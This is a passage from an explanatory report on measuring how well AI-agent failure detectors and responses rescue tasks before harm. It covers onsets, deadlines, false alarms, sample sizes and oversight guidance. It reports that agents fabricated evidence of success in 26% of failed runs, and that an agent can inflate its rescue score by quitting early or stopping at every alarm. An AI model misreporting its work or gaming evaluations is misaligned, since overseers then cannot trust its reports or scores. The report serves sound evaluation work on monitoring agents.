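Most of the 12 models are small, but a further test on 18 of the mistakes suggests that they were not simply incapable of the tasks. When the software repaired the damage itself, the task completion rate of ten of the models was 44 percentage points higher than without help.

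The separate scores are most useful when they differ. Of the 84 phone-app runs that completed the task, 40 left the original mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment. With a repair plan, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 10 of 38 customer-service mistakes but achieved no recoveries because it left the users' requests unfinished. Agents also undid some of their corrections: in one of the three task groups, agents with a plan corrected the mistake in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

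### Results that agree because everything failed

Testers often want to know which response, such as retrying, checking the last result or handing over to another agent, works best from a given state. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result may be unreliable even when the same response wins in repeated experiments.

One experiment covered 864 attempts from 12 failed Recovery-Bench states, using three GPT-5.6 models and three responses. When the smallest model, Luna, tried each response once per round, two rounds agreed on the best response or responses 85.4% of the time. But the chosen responses succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. The rounds agreed so often because nearly every attempt failed, which usually left all three responses tied for first with a score of zero.

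Two rounds can agree most of the time even when the responses rarely work. Suppose each round tries three responses, and each response works 2% of the time. The chance that all six attempts fail is 0.98⁶, or about 89%, so the rounds agree at least that often.

More attempts would break the ties but would not show how good the winner is. Xu and colleagues prove that two responses with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners as two with rates of 20% and 10%. Swapping successes and failures turns the first pair's rates into 10% and 20%, and swapping the responses' names then gives 20% and 10%. The winner depends only on the difference between the responses, which is the same after both swaps.

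The paper recommends reporting three measures alongside the agreement between rounds: the success rate on new attempts, the average success rate of all responses, and the share of comparisons in which everything failed. In its experiment, 487 of the 864 attempts failed because the model did not follow the test's protocol, so the 1.4% partly reflects how well the models handled the test software.

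### Fixing the onset and finding the deadline

A test of rescue can borrow from all of these designs. The tester should choose the onset of each problem before any detector runs, by injecting a fault at a set step or restoring a saved mistake. If the detector defined the onsets, the problems it missed would not be counted, and flagging trivial problems would raise its rescue rate by adding easy rescues. Hospitals that record more mild complications lower their failure-to-rescue rates in the same way.

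The tester also needs to mark the last recoverable moment, and the obvious way is to read the record afterwards. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, had two people mark the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed coding runs and the point after which the run never got back on course. The median gap between the two was one step. A separate model that read the runs as they unfolded flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the second point. However, a run that never got back on course might have done so on another attempt, so these marks may place the last recoverable moment too early.

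Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by making further attempts. They restored a failed coding run at one step after another and let the agent continue many times from each:

V(t) = the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t

The point of no return is the earliest step at which the upper 95% limit on V, the chance of success after restarting from that step, is at or below 15%. If 24 restarts from a step all fail, the upper limit is about 10%, which meets this threshold. The method took an average of 331 restarts per failed run.

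An AI judge that reads the transcript is much cheaper but a poor substitute. Shen and colleagues asked four models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs. The models marked 162 steps, of which 43 came after the point of no return and only seven matched the step where the chance of success fell most.

These restarts show when the agent can no longer recover on its own, but a response that restores a backup may still work long after that. To find the last recoverable moment, the tester therefore has to trigger the planned response at each restart, as Haider and colleagues did when they replayed the robot arm's drops.

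Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs state by state and found that in nine of them, the mistaken action itself made correction impossible. In 14, a fix was still available when the run ended, and the other seven were unclear. An alarm after the action would come too late in those nine runs, so a detector has to inspect the action before the software carries it out.

A time-to-detection score may not account for the deadline for rescue. *CatchBench* (2026) defines time to detection as the earliest point in a run at which a detector's AUROC reaches 0.70. A detector that reaches that threshold a quarter of the way through is still too late if the agent deletes the database in its first few steps.

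### Scores for each step and a fault-free baseline

The tester can then report four rates:

1. Timely warnings, as a share of all onsets.
2. Responses, as a share of timely warnings.
3. Rescues, as a share of all onsets.
4. Task recoveries, as a share of all onsets.

The tester has to define serious harm for each scenario in advance, for example as a second charge to the same customer. The tester then has to check the environment for that harm rather than rely on the agent's report. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually once the run could no longer be saved. The test also has to continue for a while after an apparent rescue, in case the agent undoes it.

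Definitions of recovery vary widely. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which analyses 12,163 failed robot actions, counts a recovery when a later action achieves what the failed one was meant to do, even if the episode then fails. This is a sensible measure of local repair, but a robot could score well on it and still cause harm later, for example by dropping a pan of hot oil.

The baseline needs repeated fault-free runs because agents vary from one attempt to the next, as Kraishan's comparison of such runs showed. Suppose an agent completes each task 70% of the time. If the tester selects tasks the agent completed once and adds a harmless fault, the agent will still fail 30% of the time, and the tester will wrongly blame the fault. Sah and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same random seed for the runs with and without the fault, though companies that host models don't guarantee that the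 same seed will produce identical answers. Ten fault-free runs of each task would show how often the agent fails without the fault.

### Finding the weak link with a two-by-two comparison

The four rates measure what happened, but not how much a better detector or a better response would help. To measure that, the tester can run the same onsets with each combination of two alarm sources and two responses. The alarm comes either from the real detector or from the test software, which raises it exactly at the onset. The response is either the agent's own or a prepared one that the software carries out, such as restoring a backup.

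The table gives invented rescue rates for four systems, calculated with the formula from the first section. In every case, 10% of onsets end well without a response.

| Weak link | Real detector, own response | Perfect detector, own response | Real detector, prepared response | Perfect detector, prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 32% | 34% | 82% | 90% |
| Detector | 24% | 82% | 26% | 90% |
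| Both | 15% | 34% | 26% | 90% |
| No working response | 13% | 13% | 19% | 20% |

In the top row, perfect detection would add two points and a prepared response would add 50, so the developer should work on the response. The developer can then use the response rate to tell whether the agent ignores alarms or acts on them and fails. In the second row, the pattern is reversed, so the developer should work on detection.

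The third row is easy to misread. A perfect detector alone adds 19 points and a prepared response alone adds 11, but together they add 75. A developer who tried one improvement at a time might conclude that neither was worth much.

In the last row, four onsets in five go without rescue even with a perfect alarm and a prepared response. The developer needs a different response or a way to prevent the onset, such as requiring confirmation before a deletion. The developer can also extend the deadline, as Railway did for deleted volumes.

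When a test compares a detector's alarm with a perfect one, both alarms must give the agent the same information. If the perfect alarm also names the faulty step, the comparison mixes the benefit of better timing with the benefit of a diagnosis. The comparison is easiest when the detector and the response are separate programs, because a tester can replace either one without changing the other. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), for instance, an agent operates a desktop computer, a separate model watches for errors, and a recovery agent takes over with its own instructions and a limit of ten steps.

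A fifth version, with the alarm hidden, measures how often things turn out well without a response. A sixth, with a dummy response, is worth adding because an interruption alone can change the outcome. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied runs of simulated household tasks at the same point and had the agent look at its surroundings again in one copy. Looking again rescued ten of the 67 tasks in which the agent had been working from outdated information. Eight of those ten also succeeded when the software performed the same look but hid the result from the agent, so fresh information cannot explain most of the benefit.

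### When false alarms cost more than rescues gain

Every test so far starts from an onset, but in ordinary use most alarms come when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks, of which 100 have an onset, and a new detector leads to 30 extra rescues. It also raises an alarm in 5% of the other 9,900 tasks, and one response in ten does damage:

9,900 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 49.5 harms

The detector rescues 30 tasks and harms about 50, so the owner would be better off without it. To break even, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 3%, or make the response safer so that it does damage only 6% of the time.

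This sum treats every harm as equally serious. If the onsets could destroy a database and a false alarm would only spoil a restaurant booking, the detector could still be well worth having. The tester should decide how to weigh these harms before seeing the results.

Responding to false alarms does damage in experiments. In Xiao and colleagues' household tasks, looking again when the agent's information was already correct rescued two of 106 tasks and spoiled six. When the information was outdated, looking again rescued 17 and spoiled ten, but an average would show only the net gain of seven.

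Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found much larger losses with a detector that had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that required several steps of research, the success rate of one model, MiniMax M2.1, fell from 64% to 38%. They explain the result as follows:

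change in success = failure rate × share of failures recovered − success rate × share of successes spoiled

As with AEGIS, the balance gets worse the more often an agent succeeds without help. Vasudev and colleagues therefore suggest running a 50-task pilot before switching on a detector. In one pilot, an agent failed 89% of the time, and the responses recovered 12% of its failures but spoiled 56% of its successes. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 points for these figures, and a larger, 202-task test showed a gain of 2.8 points with the warning.

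A pilot that small can reveal a disaster but can't rule out rare harm. The published percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, and only 16 successes, nine of which the responses spoiled. Even if all 16 were independent, the true share of spoiled successes could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%.

Ruling out harm takes many ordinary runs. Xiao and colleagues built a more selective system that looks again only when it predicts that doing so will help. It never intervened in 75 fault-free runs, but its true intervention rate on such runs could still be nearly 4%. In the 10,000-task example, the detector has to harm fewer than 30 of the 9,900 ordinary tasks, or 0.3%. To be reasonably sure of that, a tester would need to run about 1,000 ordinary tasks without any harm.

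### How many onsets a test needs

If an agent rescues 30 of 50 onsets, its rescue rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%. With 300 rescues in 500 onsets, the interval narrows to 56% to 64%. Fifty onsets are enough to show that a system's rescue rate is very low, but distinguishing a 60% rate from a 70% rate takes about 350 onsets per system, or somewhat fewer if both systems face the same onsets.

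Small differences can take far more attempts to detect. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, if the best of several responses led by 40 percentage points, a cautious statistical test nearly always identified it after 128 attempts at each response. If it led by six points, the test almost never identified it, even after 512 attempts.

These numbers assume that the onsets are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Sah and colleagues ran 960 paired trials of each response, but on only 12 tasks. Labelling each request so that a server could recognise a repeat improved recovery by 10.7 points over simple retrying, with an interval from 0 to 24 points. If 500 onsets come from 25 scenarios with 20 runs each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 48 independent onsets, so new scenarios add more information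 than extra repeats.

### Objections to measuring rescue

The final outcome is enough for somebody choosing between two finished products who cares only about how much harm each one causes. But the outcome has to include all the harm, and a task-success score does not, as the phone-app runs with duplicate payments show. Outcomes alone also give a developer little guidance on what to fix. In the invented table, one system has a weak response and another has a weak detector, so they need different repairs, but their rescue rates are similar, at 32% and 24%.

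The objection that a designed fault is not truly unfamiliar is harder to answer. Restoring real mistakes helps, but Dokme and colleagues could select only mistakes that their software could recognise, and the 57 with a known fix are mostly simple. Evaluators can also ask people who don't know how the detector works to design some of the faults, since Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector missed far more faults of this kind. Bad results on designed faults are more informative than good ones, because an agent that can't recover from a lost confirmation is unlikely to cope with a fault nobody has thought of, but an agent that can recover may still fail.

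Rescue scores also depend on the environment, sometimes more than on the agent. In tests by Sah and colleagues, only three of the 12 tasks used a server that could recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When they gave the servers in all 12 tasks this ability, conditional recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2% with the same two models, and the duplicates disappeared. A rescue rate therefore describes the whole system, and a developer should measure it with the servers, permissions and backups the agent will use. It may also be much easier to improve rescue by changing a server than by retraining a model.

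Finally, an agent can raise its rescue rate by giving up. If it quits before the planned fault, it never meets an onset, and if it stops at every alarm, it avoids most of the harm it could cause. The tester can prevent early quitting from affecting the score by restoring each agent to a state just after the onset. To show whether an agent stops too often, the tester can report how many ordinary tasks it completes. In the 10,000-task example, an agent that stops at every false alarm abandons 495 tasks. The tester also has to count harm from doing nothing, which the safety score in Bonagiri and colleagues' test of quitting left out.

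### What current guidance asks for

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and campaign groups, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* with authors from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. The report calls for automated systems that watch an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and "either halt execution or escalate to human oversight". How strong these systems need to be depends on the stakes, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent has, for example to choose its own tools.

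This goes further than asking for an accurate detector, because it includes a response. The guidance also warns that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. But its summary sets no deadline for the response and no standard for how often the response should prevent harm. The delivery van's monitor flagged an anomaly and halted the vehicle, but the van braked too late for the man in the tree costume. ISO 26262 does set a deadline for responding to faults in cars.

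Partnership on AI also asks for more research and regulatory guidance on how to evaluate failure detection. Its three factors could help testers decide where to focus. An agent that drafts website text may need only a small pilot. An agent that transfers money, a step the guidance lists as irreversible, needs to be tested on many more onsets, and testers should check whether the alarm comes before the payment leaves the account.
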